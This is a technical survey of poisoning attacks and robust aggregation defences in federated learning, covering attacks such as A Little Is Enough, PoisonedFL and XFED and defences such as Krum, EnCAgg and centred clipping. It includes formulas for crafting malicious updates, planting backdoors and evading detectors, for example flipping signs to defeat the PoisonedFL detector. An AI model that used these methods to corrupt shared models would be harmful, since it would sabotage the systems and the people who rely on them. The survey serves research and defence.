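Most defences train one model on all the updates, rather than splitting clients into groups, and try to limit the effect of any updates that lie far from the rest. An attacker can get around this by sending updates that lie close to the rest.

### Four rules on seven numbers

Suppose a model has a single parameter and seven clients send the updates 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 100. The client that sent 100 is malicious. The six honest updates average 4.7, but all seven average 18.3. Let $n$ be the number of clients and $m$ the number of malicious clients the server prepares for. Here $n = 7$ and $m = 1$.

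The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter separately, which is 5 here. The *trimmed mean* drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, which gives 5.4. One variant instead averages the $n - 2m$ values nearest the median.

Krum compares whole updates. For each one, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n - m - 2$ nearest neighbours, here four. It adopts only the update with the smallest total. The update 4 has its nearest neighbours at distances 1, 1, 2 and 3, so its total is 15, the lowest of the seven.

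Because Krum compares updates only by overall distance, it can miss a huge change to one parameter. In a model with a million parameters, where honest values of each parameter have a standard deviation of 1, two honest updates are about 1,414 apart. An update that matches the honest mean except in one parameter, where it is off by 1,000, is also about 1,414 from a typical honest update.

*Bulyan* (El Mhamdi et al., 2018) closes this gap by combining Krum with a trimmed mean. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the update it picks each time, until it has $n - 2m$ updates. For each parameter, it then averages the $n - 4m$ values nearest the median of that selection. In the example, it selects five values and averages three. If all five are honest, the result is between 4 and 5. Bulyan can tolerate malicious clients as long as they make up slightly less than a quarter of the total,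 while the other three rules are designed for almost half.

All four rules neutralise the malicious value of 100. Their guarantees are weaker against a malicious value inside the honest range, and how much weaker depends on the variance of the honest updates. Krum's proof requires the spread of honest updates to be small relative to the gradient, and Bulyan inherits this condition when it uses Krum to select updates.

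For the median, *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) adapts a result that Yin and colleagues proved in 2018. It assumes that all $h$ honest clients draw their examples from one distribution. Let $\mu$ be the true mean of one parameter's update, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the honest clients' values, and $\alpha$ the malicious share of clients. Then, with probability at least $1 - 4e^{-2r}$,

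$$|\text{median} - \mu| \le C\sigma\left(\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{r}{h}} + \frac{0.47\,\gamma}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how skewed the data are, $N$ is the smallest number of examples any honest client holds, and $C$ is a constant that depends on how far the bracket stays below one half. More clients and more data shrink the last two terms, but $C\sigma\alpha$ remains.

With 51 clients, 10 of them malicious, and $r = 2$ (about 93% confidence), the bracket is 0.42 if the data are not skewed. The constant from Yin and colleagues' proof then limits the median's error to about 2.7 standard deviations of the honest values. Their proof for the trimmed mean gives a similar kind of bound but also requires extreme honest values to be very rare.

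### Shifting every parameter a little

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack that uses this allowance in every parameter at once. The attacker first trains its own clients honestly and calculates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of their values for each parameter $j$. If all clients draw data from the same distribution, these figures are good estimates for everyone. Every malicious client then sends the same vector, whose entry for parameter $j$ is

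$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j .$$

The attacker doesn't need to see honest clients' updates or know which rule the server uses.

Baruch and colleagues choose $z$ as the largest shift at which the malicious value can still become the median. In their example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients whose values lie farther out than its own. In the preprint, they take the point below which 96% of normally distributed values fall (48 of 50), which gives $z = 1.75$.

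That calculation counts the malicious clients among the random values, but only the 26 honest values vary. Of these, 24 (92.3%) should fall below the malicious value, which gives $z = 1.43$. One of the paper's public reviews from the NeurIPS 2019 conference contains this corrected formula, and the published version apparently uses it. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) also describes the attack this way.

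Neither formula accounts for the shifts of 1.0 to 1.5 used in the experiments. Most experiments had 12 malicious clients out of 51, so the attacker needed 14 honest clients with values beyond its own. For this setup, the preprint's formula gives $z \approx 0.60$ and the corrected one gives about 0.36. With fewer malicious clients, the corrected formula allows even smaller shifts. For a large number of clients, it gives 0.14 when 10% are malicious and 0.01 when 1% are.

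Later researchers have mostly chosen $z$ by hand. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the calculated value was ineffective with few clients, and uses a value slightly above 1. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets $z$ to 1, and *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a range from 0 to 1.

### Why the shifted update looks typical

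An update shifted from the honest mean by one standard deviation in every parameter is about as far from that mean as a typical honest update. This distance is the honest spread $S$, where $S^2$ is the sum of $\sigma_j^2$ over all parameters. Two honest updates deviate from the mean independently, so their squared distance is about $2S^2$, and they lie about $1.41S$ apart.

The malicious update lies $zS$ from the mean. An honest client's random deviation has nothing to do with the attacker's shift, so the two squared lengths add up here as well, and the distance between the malicious update and a typical honest one is about

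$$\sqrt{1 + z^2}\;S .$$

At $z = 0.5$ the malicious update is $1.12S$ from an honest update, which is closer than honest updates are to one another. At $z = 1$ the distance is $1.41S$, the same as between two honest updates, and at $z = 1.5$ it is $1.80S$.

Identical copies also help the attacker against Krum, because they lie at distance zero from each other. With 10 malicious clients out of 51, Krum counts 39 neighbours. At $z = 1$, a malicious update has nine copies at distance zero and 30 honest neighbours at a squared distance of $2S^2$, for a total of $60S^2$. An honest update has 39 neighbours at a squared distance of $2S^2$, for a total of $78S^2$, so Krum selects the malicious one. A server could reject exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

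By the same calculation, Krum should select one of 12 identical copies as long as $z$ is below about 1.36. In the MNIST tests, it selected copies with $z = 1.5$, so this simple geometric calculation underestimates the attack there.

### Why plain averaging did best

On CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues trained a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. They then made 20% of the clients malicious and set $z = 1$. The reported falls in accuracy, including one of 66%, must be relative to 59.6%, since a fall of 66 percentage points would take accuracy below zero.

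| Rule | Reported fall | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | About 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | About 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | About 29% |
| Krum | 66% | About 20% |

The order was the same on MNIST with 24% malicious clients and $z = 1.5$. On CIFAR-10, only 5% malicious clients cut Krum's accuracy by 33%.

Averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If a fifth of the clients shift a parameter by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations. Krum uses a single client's update, so its result can move by the full standard deviation.

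The trimmed mean falls in between. Baruch and colleagues used the variant that keeps the values nearest the median. With 51 clients, 10 of them malicious, it keeps 31 values. If the honest values are normally distributed, those 31 include nearly all the malicious ones, because the malicious values are close to the median, on one side of it. The rule mostly discards honest values on the other side, and the result moves by about half a standard deviation. Bulyan also increases the malicious share, since the ten malicious updates can make up nearly a third of the 31 that its first step selects.

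Another experiment supports this explanation. Baruch and colleagues had every client apply the shift and used plain averaging, so the model moved by the full amount. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 28.4% with a shift of half a standard deviation and to 20.9% with a shift of one. The 20.9% nearly matches the accuracy under Krum, as expected if Krum picked a malicious update in most rounds. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4% with the same shifts. Baruch and colleagues attribute the smaller drop on MNIST to the easier task, on which clients soon agree about the right direction.

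These losses come from repeating a small shift in the same direction for hundreds of rounds. Honest deviations change from round to round and largely cancel in the average, but the attacker's shift does neither.

A server can't safely return to averaging, because averaging lets a single malicious client replace the model. An attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could have one client attack averaging and the rest attack the robust rules.

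### Backdoors inside the honest range

An attacker can also plant a backdoor while staying within the same range. The attacker starts from the estimated honest mean and trains on backdoored examples, with a penalty for moving away from that mean. The penalty is weaker for parameters with a larger standard deviation across honest clients, so the attacker can change those parameters more. Finally, the attacker clips any value outside $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$ to the edge of the range.

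Baruch and colleagues used 12 malicious clients out of 51 and a range of only 0.2 standard deviations. The trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of an image, and the attacker's target label was 0. The table gives the share of triggered images that received this label and the ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Backdoor on MNIST | Backdoor on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
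|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

On MNIST, ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point under every rule. On CIFAR-10 it fell by 4 to 8 points, which is more noticeable, though the server's operator might not know what accuracy to expect from a new model. The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* adds CIFAR-100, where the backdoor also reduced ordinary accuracy.

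Averaging resisted this backdoor because the attacker had made it so weak. When Baruch and colleagues widened the range to one standard deviation on MNIST and gave the backdoor more weight in training, it succeeded 100% of the time under averaging, and ordinary accuracy was still 95.6%.

### Did the attack break the proofs?

One NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether showing that defences fail outside their own assumptions was a tautology. The meta-reviewer also asked for a clearer account of the setting, since the attacked methods might still be robust in their original one.

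The reviewers have a point, because the attack does its damage when the honest spread is large relative to the gradient, and Krum's proof doesn't cover that case. In the earlier example, the proof required the gradient to be more than nine times as long as the honest spread. A shift of length $S$ can then turn the update by only about 6 degrees, so the model still improves. The published abstract of *A Little Is Enough* states that the attack requires high enough variance between the clients' gradients.

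But the condition is easy to meet. Baruch and colleagues assumed identically distributed data, so the clients' updates in their tests differed mainly because each client trained separately on a different sample. In federated learning, clients also have different kinds of data, which makes $\sigma_j$ larger and lets an attacker move the model farther with the same $z$.

Heterogeneity can also hurt the attacker, who uses the malicious clients' own data to estimate the mean and spread of honest updates. If the malicious phones all belong to nurses, those estimates may be poor. A third reviewer asked how many clients would make a representative sample, and whether the 12 malicious clients in the experiments had used only their own data.

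Another reviewer wanted a test against DRACO, a defence that has several machines compute the same gradients so that the server can compare the results. DRACO requires no assumption about how much honest gradients vary. It works for a company that distributes its own data among its machines, but in federated learning it would require clients such as hospitals to share patient records.

### Choosing the shift by optimisation

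Later attacks replace the fixed number of standard deviations with an explicit objective. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's *inner-product manipulation* tries to give the server's update a negative inner product with the honest mean update $\bar g$. Özfatura and colleagues explain that gradient descent relies on this product being non-negative. To make it negative, malicious clients send a small negative multiple of the honest mean, such as $-0.1\,\bar g$.

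This update lies $1.1\|\bar g\|$ from the honest mean. If $S$ is larger than that, the malicious update looks more typical than an honest one, and Krum may select it, moving the model a small step backwards. $S$ is more likely to exceed this distance as training converges and $\bar g$ shrinks. Under plain averaging with 20% malicious clients, the server's update would be $0.78\,\bar g$, which would only slow training down.

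Minghong Fang and colleagues (2020) assumed that the attacker knows the aggregation rule. The attacker can then run a copy of the rule on its own clients' honest updates and search for the update that goes furthest against the honest direction while still being accepted. The FLTrust paper used this kind of attack on Krum.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) introduced two attacks that don't require knowing the server's aggregation rule. The *min-max* attack starts from the mean of the honest updates and moves as far as possible in a harmful direction, as long as the result is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The *min-sum* attack instead keeps the malicious update's total squared distance to all honest updates no higher than the largest such total for any honest update.

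An unusual honest client can allow both the min-max and min-sum attacks to shift the malicious update further from the honest mean. If every honest update lies exactly $S$ from the mean, both attacks allow a shift of about $S$. Suppose instead that one client out of many sends an update $3S$ from the mean, which puts it about $3.16S$ from a typical honest update. Min-sum then allows a shift of nearly $3S$ in any direction, because the limit is set by the outlier's total squared distance to the other honest updates. A min-max update must also stay within $3.16S$ of the outlier, so it can shift by $3S$ only in the outlier's direction. In an unrelated direction, its limit is still about $S$.

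These attacks work best if malicious clients share their honest updates and agree on what to send. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that this coordination is impractical at scale, partly because defenders could detect the communication. They propose malware that acts alone on each phone.

In XFED, each malicious client computes an honest update from its own data and pushes it in the opposite direction. The client uses the global models it has received to decide how far to push. Mouri and colleagues reason that once training has settled, successive global models are about as far apart as honest updates are from each other. For each parameter, the client takes the median change between rounds and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector is the length of the push.

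Neves's MIGO plants backdoors through small updates. The attacker can also adjust selected layers, such as the output layer, to resemble those it expects from honest clients. MIGO targets both rare inputs and inputs from classes that honest clients don't have. Neves got the idea of targeting missing classes from a crash in which a Tesla hit a camel. If honest clients' training data include no camels, those clients have no examples to correct an attacker's label for camels.

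| Attack | What the attacker tries to achieve | Limit on the update | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | A steady shift in every parameter | $z$ standard deviations per parameter | Its own clients' honest updates |
| Inner-product manipulation | A server update that points backwards | A small multiple of the honest mean | An estimate of the honest mean |
| Fang and colleagues | The strongest push against the honest direction | Whatever the server's rule accepts | Its clients' honest updates and the rule |
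| Min-max | The longest push in a harmful direction | Largest distance between honest updates | A sample of honest updates |
| Min-sum | The longest push in a harmful direction | Largest total distance for an honest update | A sample of honest updates |
| XFED | A push against the client's own honest update | Typical changes in past global models | One device and the models it receives |
| MIGO | A backdoor | A set distance from the global model | Its own clients' data and models |

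### How the attacks compare

Mouri and colleagues tested most of these attacks with 20% malicious clients. The table shows by how many percentage points each attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. The FLAME defence groups updates by similarity before combining them.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-max | Min-sum | Fang and colleagues | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
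| Plain averaging | 86.5% | 38.9 | 22.1 | 23.6 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
| Median | 82.4% | 18.8 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 34.6 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 38.6 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 22.4 | 20.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 62.2 | 28.4 | 28.2 | Not tested | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.7 | 7.7 | 6.9 | Not tested | 8.8 |

XFED did the most damage overall, even though its clients know very little. The robust rules still helped. XFED reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing under averaging, but accuracy stayed at about 60% under Multi-Krum. FLTrust, which has clean data, was the most robust.

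Mouri and colleagues describe A Little Is Enough as ineffective in most cases once the server uses a defence. That fits their results on MNIST, where the attack lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points against every defence, but not those on CIFAR-10. Averaging also no longer has a consistent advantage against the attack. On MNIST, averaging lost 5 points, fewer than the median, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than all three.

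Most of these tests used identically distributed data, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a 20% share of malicious clients far too high to be realistic for phones. XFED removes the need for infected phones to communicate with each other, but the attacker still has to infect them. In one simulation, the attacker controlled 10,000 of 50,000 clients, and the server chose 500 of the 50,000 per round.

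### Defences that look for a shared direction

The server can detect the malicious updates more easily if it looks at the directions in which updates vary as well as the distances between them. In the example with 10 malicious clients out of 51 and $z = 1$, the attackers all shift their updates in the same direction, which creates a variance of about $0.16S^2$ along it. The 41 honest updates vary in up to 40 directions, so if their variation is evenly spread, the variance along each is only about $0.02S^2$. The attack therefore stands out in a *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

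An attacker can stay within the spread of honest updates by pushing less, or by pushing in a direction in which honest clients already differ a lot. The second option is easier when clients are heterogeneous. For example, if updates from nurses and commuters change a keyboard model in opposite directions, honest updates already have high variance along that axis.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines this analysis with a reference set of at least two clients that the server must know are honest. The server projects all updates onto the two directions of greatest variance and groups those that are close together, using the distances between the known honest clients to set the threshold. It then finds the group that contains the known honest clients, or the one nearest to them, and removes members that are too far from any known honest update.

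Some honest updates are so unusual that they fall outside the group. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the group's edge. When the server groups the updates again, these points can connect honest outliers to the group. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the real updates that remain.

The tests used 20 clients on CIFAR-10. At most 10% or 60% of updates were malicious in any round, because malicious clients sometimes behaved honestly to avoid suspicion. FLGuardian, another recent defence, groups updates separately for each layer of the network.

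| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough, 10% | Min-max, 10% | A Little Is Enough, 60% | Min-max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% | 16.7% | 17.1% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 17.1% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
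| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

EnCAgg barely outperforms FLGuardian when 10% of clients are malicious. Its advantage is at 60%, where a defence that relies on the majority accepts the attackers' updates. EnCAgg's server can still identify the honest minority by using two or more clients already known to be honest.

Krum's good result at 10% seems to contradict the 2019 experiments, in which it did worst, but the number of malicious copies may explain the difference. With 2 malicious clients out of 20, each malicious update has only one identical copy, so by the earlier calculation Krum should choose an honest update once $z$ exceeds about 1.06. Zhang and colleagues also describe the attack as pushing against the honest mean, unlike the original, and do not give its strength. That may be why it hurt averaging so much.

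EnCAgg was also tested against an attack tailored to it. The attacker knows the defence and the honest updates, keeps its updates close to honest ones in the two directions that the server examines, and makes its harmful changes in the others. If it pushes too hard in one of these other directions, the variance there grows until that direction becomes one of the two that the server examines. With EnCAgg, the model kept 97.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. This test must have used MNIST, because the CIFAR-10 model reached only about 82% even without an attack. The tailored attack may do more damage on a harder task.

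EnCAgg comes with a convergence argument that Zhang and colleagues describe as valid for any share of malicious clients. It provides little protection against such hidden changes. Even if a malicious update looks close to an honest one in the two examined directions, the proof allows their full squared distance to exceed that visible part by

$$2(n-1)(d-2)\lambda_2,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\lambda_2$ is the variance in the second direction. With 20 clients and the 11 million parameters of ResNet-18, the hidden difference could be about 20,000 times the standard deviation in that direction. The argument then requires the honest gradient to be large enough to outweigh this, so it again depends on a low variance among the updates.

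Reducing the spread of honest updates also leaves the attacker less room. For example, if clients have different mixes of classes, each can weight its training examples so that every class counts equally. This brings honest updates closer together, though it cannot remove differences between clients' examples of the same class.

A server can also have clients send only part of each update. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) tests a method in which clients share only 20% of the model's parameters per round. The task is conformal prediction, in which a model gives a range of answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. In these tests, the 2019 attack A Little Is Enough still degraded Krum and Multi-Krum, while the partial-sharing method stayed close to the intended rate. A method that shares every parameter may do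 better if communication is not a constraint. The paper does not claim protection against an attacker who fully adapts to the defence.

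## Small biases over many rounds, and defences that use history

A Little Is Enough does damage by repeating a small shift over hundreds of rounds. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the server uses plain averaging. Each malicious client sends the honest mean plus the same vector, whose length $S$ equals the honest spread.

The ten shifts together move the average by $0.2S$. The 40 honest clients also deviate from their mean by about $S$ each, but in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up. Their combined deviation is $\sqrt{40}\,S$, or about $6.3S$, and dividing by 50 gives noise of about $0.13S$ in the average. In a single round, the bias is therefore only about one and a half times the noise.

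Over many rounds, the bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the noise grows only with its square root because it changes direction each time. After 100 rounds, the bias has moved the model by $20S$ and the noise by about $1.3S$. An attacker who behaves honestly in alternate rounds to gain the server's trust, as Zhang and colleagues allow in their tests of EnCAgg, still moves the model by $10S$. CRFL's theorem doesn't cover this build-up because it assumes a single attack round.

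### When honest training pulls the model back

These figures assume that nothing pulls the model back. In reality, once the model has moved away from its best parameters, honest gradients point back towards them, and they grow with the distance. Suppose that training removes a share $\kappa$ of the displacement in each round. The displacement $x_t$ caused by the attack then follows

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,x_t + 0.2S,$$

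and settles at $0.2S/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the attacker can hold the model $2S$ away from where it should be. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the limit is $20S$, and with $\kappa = 0$ there is none.

For backdoors on rare inputs, which honest updates hardly affect, $\kappa$ is close to zero.

Lowering the learning rate near the end of training, the usual way to reduce noise, can remove nearly all of the noise but leaves the bias in the final model unchanged. Halving the learning rate halves both $S$ and $\kappa$, so the bias, $0.2S/\kappa$, stays the same, while the noise, which settles at about $0.13S/\sqrt{2\kappa}$, falls.

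### Rules that ignore who sent what

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that more robust rules have the same problem. Their theorem covers every *permutation-invariant* rule, meaning one whose result would not change if someone reshuffled the clients' names in each round. Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean all belong to this class. For any such rule, there is a simple convex problem on which the final loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least an amount of order

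$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

however long training lasts, provided there are enough clients. Here $\delta$ is the malicious share, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients, and $\mu$ the rate at which the honest gradient grows with distance from the optimum. A small $\mu$ means a weak pull, so the error can be as large as one likes.

The proof compares two situations that look the same to the server. In both, 120 clients train a model with one parameter $x$. In the first, every client is honest and usually computes the gradient $\mu x$, but in any round each has a 1 in 30 chance of drawing unusual data and computing $\mu x - 5.5\sigma$ instead. The unusual gradients are informative, so the best value of $x$ is about $0.18\sigma/\mu$.

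In the second situation, honest gradients are always $\mu x$ and the best value is 0. But 24 clients are malicious, and in each round about four of them send $\mu x - 5.5\sigma$. The server receives the same collection of numbers in both cases. Whatever value it settles on, it will be wrong by at least $0.09\sigma/\mu$ in one of them. (With 24 malicious clients, the proof holds for up to 148 rounds. Longer training requires slightly more.)

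The two situations differ only in which clients send the unusual gradients. In the first, all 120 clients send them in turn, and in the second, the same 24 always do. A server that kept records for each client would detect the difference within a few rounds. A server that kept only its own past averages would not, because its aggregation rule would still be permutation-invariant.

Such records are useful only if the attacker cannot swap accounts. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the same lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with some identification.

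### Client momentum and centred clipping

Their remedy has two parts. The first, *client momentum*, makes each client send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. In every round, an honest client computes a gradient $g_i$ on a small batch of its data, updates

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,m_i,$$

and sends $m_i$. With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages roughly the last ten gradients.

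Averaging over rounds shrinks independent noise but not a constant push. Once the running averages have settled, the spread among honest clients falls from $S$ to about $0.23S$ with $\beta = 0.9$, and to $0.07S$ with $\beta = 0.99$. A malicious client that still pushes by $S$ now stands out, so to stay hidden it has to shrink its push by the same factor. The ten attackers then move the average model in 100 rounds by $4.6S$ with $\beta = 0.9$, or $1.4S$ with $\beta = 0.99$, instead of $20S$.

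The second part, *centred clipping*, limits how far each client can pull the result away from the previous round's aggregate $v$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right).$$

The server then moves the model by $-\eta\,v_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the earlier example, the seven updates were 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 100. If the previous aggregate is 5 and the limit $\tau$ is 4, the malicious 100 counts as 9 and $v_{\text{new}}$ is 5.3, compared with an honest mean of 4.7.

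Karimireddy and colleagues did not simply add momentum to the median or Krum, because those rules can fail even without an attacker. They trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, with clients computing each gradient from a single image. Most gradients came from the two most common digits, and models trained with rules designed to find a typical gradient learned only those two, reaching about 75% accuracy. Centred clipping preserved the influence of the rarer digits, so the model learned them too.

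The convergence theorem assumes that every honest client's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the same true gradient, with variance at most $\sigma^2$, so all clients must draw their data from one distribution. The loss must be smooth but need not be convex. The malicious clients may know everything, but they must be the same ones throughout, and the proof for centred clipping allows them to make up at most 10% of the total. The average squared length of the true gradient over $T$ rounds is then of order

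$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)},$$

which goes to zero as training continues, provided $\beta$ moves closer to 1 in longer runs.

With 5 malicious clients out of 50, the bracket is 0.12 instead of 0.02, so the same precision takes about six times as many rounds, ignoring constants. The proof multiplies $\delta$ by 4,000, which raises the factor from 6 to at least 20,000. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constant, and the method works far better in practice than this factor suggests.

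The experiments used 25 clients on CIFAR-10, with the data divided evenly among them. Without momentum, the A Little Is Enough attack clearly reduced the accuracy of every robust rule, including centred clipping. With momentum, most rules improved, and centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. The main text gives 5 malicious clients for this attack and the appendix gives 11; the reported shift of 1.06 standard deviations fits 11. These are 20% and 44% of the clients, both well above the 10% that the theorem covers.

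Momentum also needs clients that take part often. A phone that the server selects once in 200 rounds has no recent gradients to average, so the method suits a group of hospitals better than a keyboard app.

### PoisonedFL

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) designed an attack whose small pushes add up over many rounds. (Yueqi Xie, the lead author, is not the Chulin Xie of CRFL.) To measure how much earlier attacks cancel themselves out, they first counted the parameters whose sign in the malicious update changed from one round to the next. If successive updates were unrelated, half the signs would change.

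On MNIST with trimmed mean, over 35% of signs changed in every round under MPAF, an attack in which fake clients pull the model towards a random one. Under the attack by Minghong Fang and colleagues, only about 10% changed for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The share then rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker picks a random sign, plus or minus, for each parameter before the first round. Every fake client then sends updates with those signs in every round. A model that moves far enough in a random direction stops working, even if the direction has nothing to do with the task.

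The attacker sets the size of the push using only the global models that the server sends out:

- It subtracts a rescaled copy of its own last update from the last change in the global model. This gives a rough estimate of the honest contribution, and the attacker copies the relative sizes of its parameters.
- It makes the update a multiple of the length of the last global change, starting with a multiple of 8.
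- It checks whether significantly more than half of the parameters have moved in the chosen directions over the past 50 rounds. If not, the server has probably been filtering out the updates, and the attacker cuts the multiple by 30%, though never below 0.5.

The check is very sensitive. In a model with a million parameters, the attack passes if 50.12% of them moved the right way.

Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selected a tenth of them in each round. The table gives the share of test images that the model misclassified, which would be 90% with random guessing. The "earlier attack" is whichever of seven did the most damage, and five of the seven had access to every honest client's update.

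| Defence | MNIST: no attack | MNIST: earlier attack | MNIST: PoisonedFL | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: earlier attack | CIFAR-10: PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.8% | 75.3% | 34.8% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% | 34.5% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 34.7% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| Clipping | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% | 35.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
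| FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 4.3% | 88.6% | 37.5% | 43.3% | 80.1% |
| FLCert | 3.3% | 6.5% | 88.1% | 37.9% | 61.6% | 90.0% |
| FLDetector | 4.7% | 99.7% | 90.0% | 34.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Across five datasets, PoisonedFL did more damage than every earlier attack in 32 of 40 cases. It was least effective on a set of shopping records with 100 classes, where the error under FLAME rose only from 12% to 28%.

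Consistency can't be the whole explanation, because A Little Is Enough also shifts every parameter the same way every round. Yet here, with a shift of 0.74 standard deviations, it raised the error on MNIST by at most about two percentage points under any of the eight defences. Its shift shrinks as honest updates become more alike, whereas PoisonedFL's pushes can grow. Under plain averaging, fake clients supply a sixth of the average, so a multiple of 8 makes each round's change about a third longer than the one before. Clipping stops this growth, but the pushes still add up. On the shopping data with clipping, PoisonedFL moved the final model about 340 units from its starting point, compared with at most 32 under the earlier attacks.

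FLCert's poor result is consistent with its certificate. With ten groups, FLCert can certify a prediction against at most 4 malicious clients, and the experiment had 240. The experiment does not show how well client momentum would have worked, because none of the eight defences uses it.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that PoisonedFL, like other attacks that rely on fake clients, is a greater threat to phone apps than to groups of banks or hospitals. With only 5% as many fake clients as honest ones, it still broke every defence tested on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

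### Comparing clients with their own past

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, use history to find malicious clients and remove them. The server predicts each client's next gradient from its last one:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

The matrix $\hat H^t$ estimates how gradients change as the model moves. The server computes it from recent changes in the global model and in the aggregated update, and uses the same matrix for every client.

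Suppose the model has one parameter $w$, a nurse's data favour $w = 9$, and a commuter's favour $w = 1$. Their gradients are $2(w-9)$ and $2(w-1)$. When $w$ moves from 4 to 5, the nurse's gradient goes from −10 to −8 and the commuter's from 6 to 8. Both rise by 2, as the formula predicts. The nurse's updates can differ from everyone else's without arousing suspicion, as long as they fit her own past updates.

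Each client's suspicion score is its average prediction error over a window of recent rounds. If the scores form more than one cluster, the server splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training. Zhang and colleagues report that the method accurately detected malicious clients under several attacks, including some tailored to it.

*FLDetector* did less well in later tests. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that it missed malicious clients in many experiments, and attributes this to differences between honest clients' data. The shared matrix may be one reason. If the nurse's gradient rises by 3 for each unit that $w$ moves, the prediction is off by 1 even though she is honest.

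PoisonedFL defeats FLDetector more directly. When the global model moves little, FLDetector's formula predicts roughly the same update as last time, so a client that repeats its previous update looks consistent. In tests by Xie and colleagues, FLDetector classified every fake client as honest on all five datasets.

On MNIST, the min-max attack raised the error to 8.5% when the server used the median alone, but to 95% when the server ran FLDetector before the median, most likely because FLDetector removed honest clients. Safeguard also filters clients by their past behaviour, and Karimireddy and colleagues call its permanent removal of clients a high-risk decision. Safeguard acts on information from the previous round, so each malicious client can get one arbitrarily large update into the model before the server excludes it.

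### Detectors and attacks since 2022

Xie and colleagues also built a detector against PoisonedFL. It counts how many signs change in each client's update between rounds and flags clients with unusually few changes. The attacker can respond by flipping a random 8% of the signs in each update and making those entries tiny. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the detector's accuracy to zero, and the attack still worked. Independent flips of 8% change only about 15% of the signs from one round to the next, which suggests that some honest clients also keep most of their signs.

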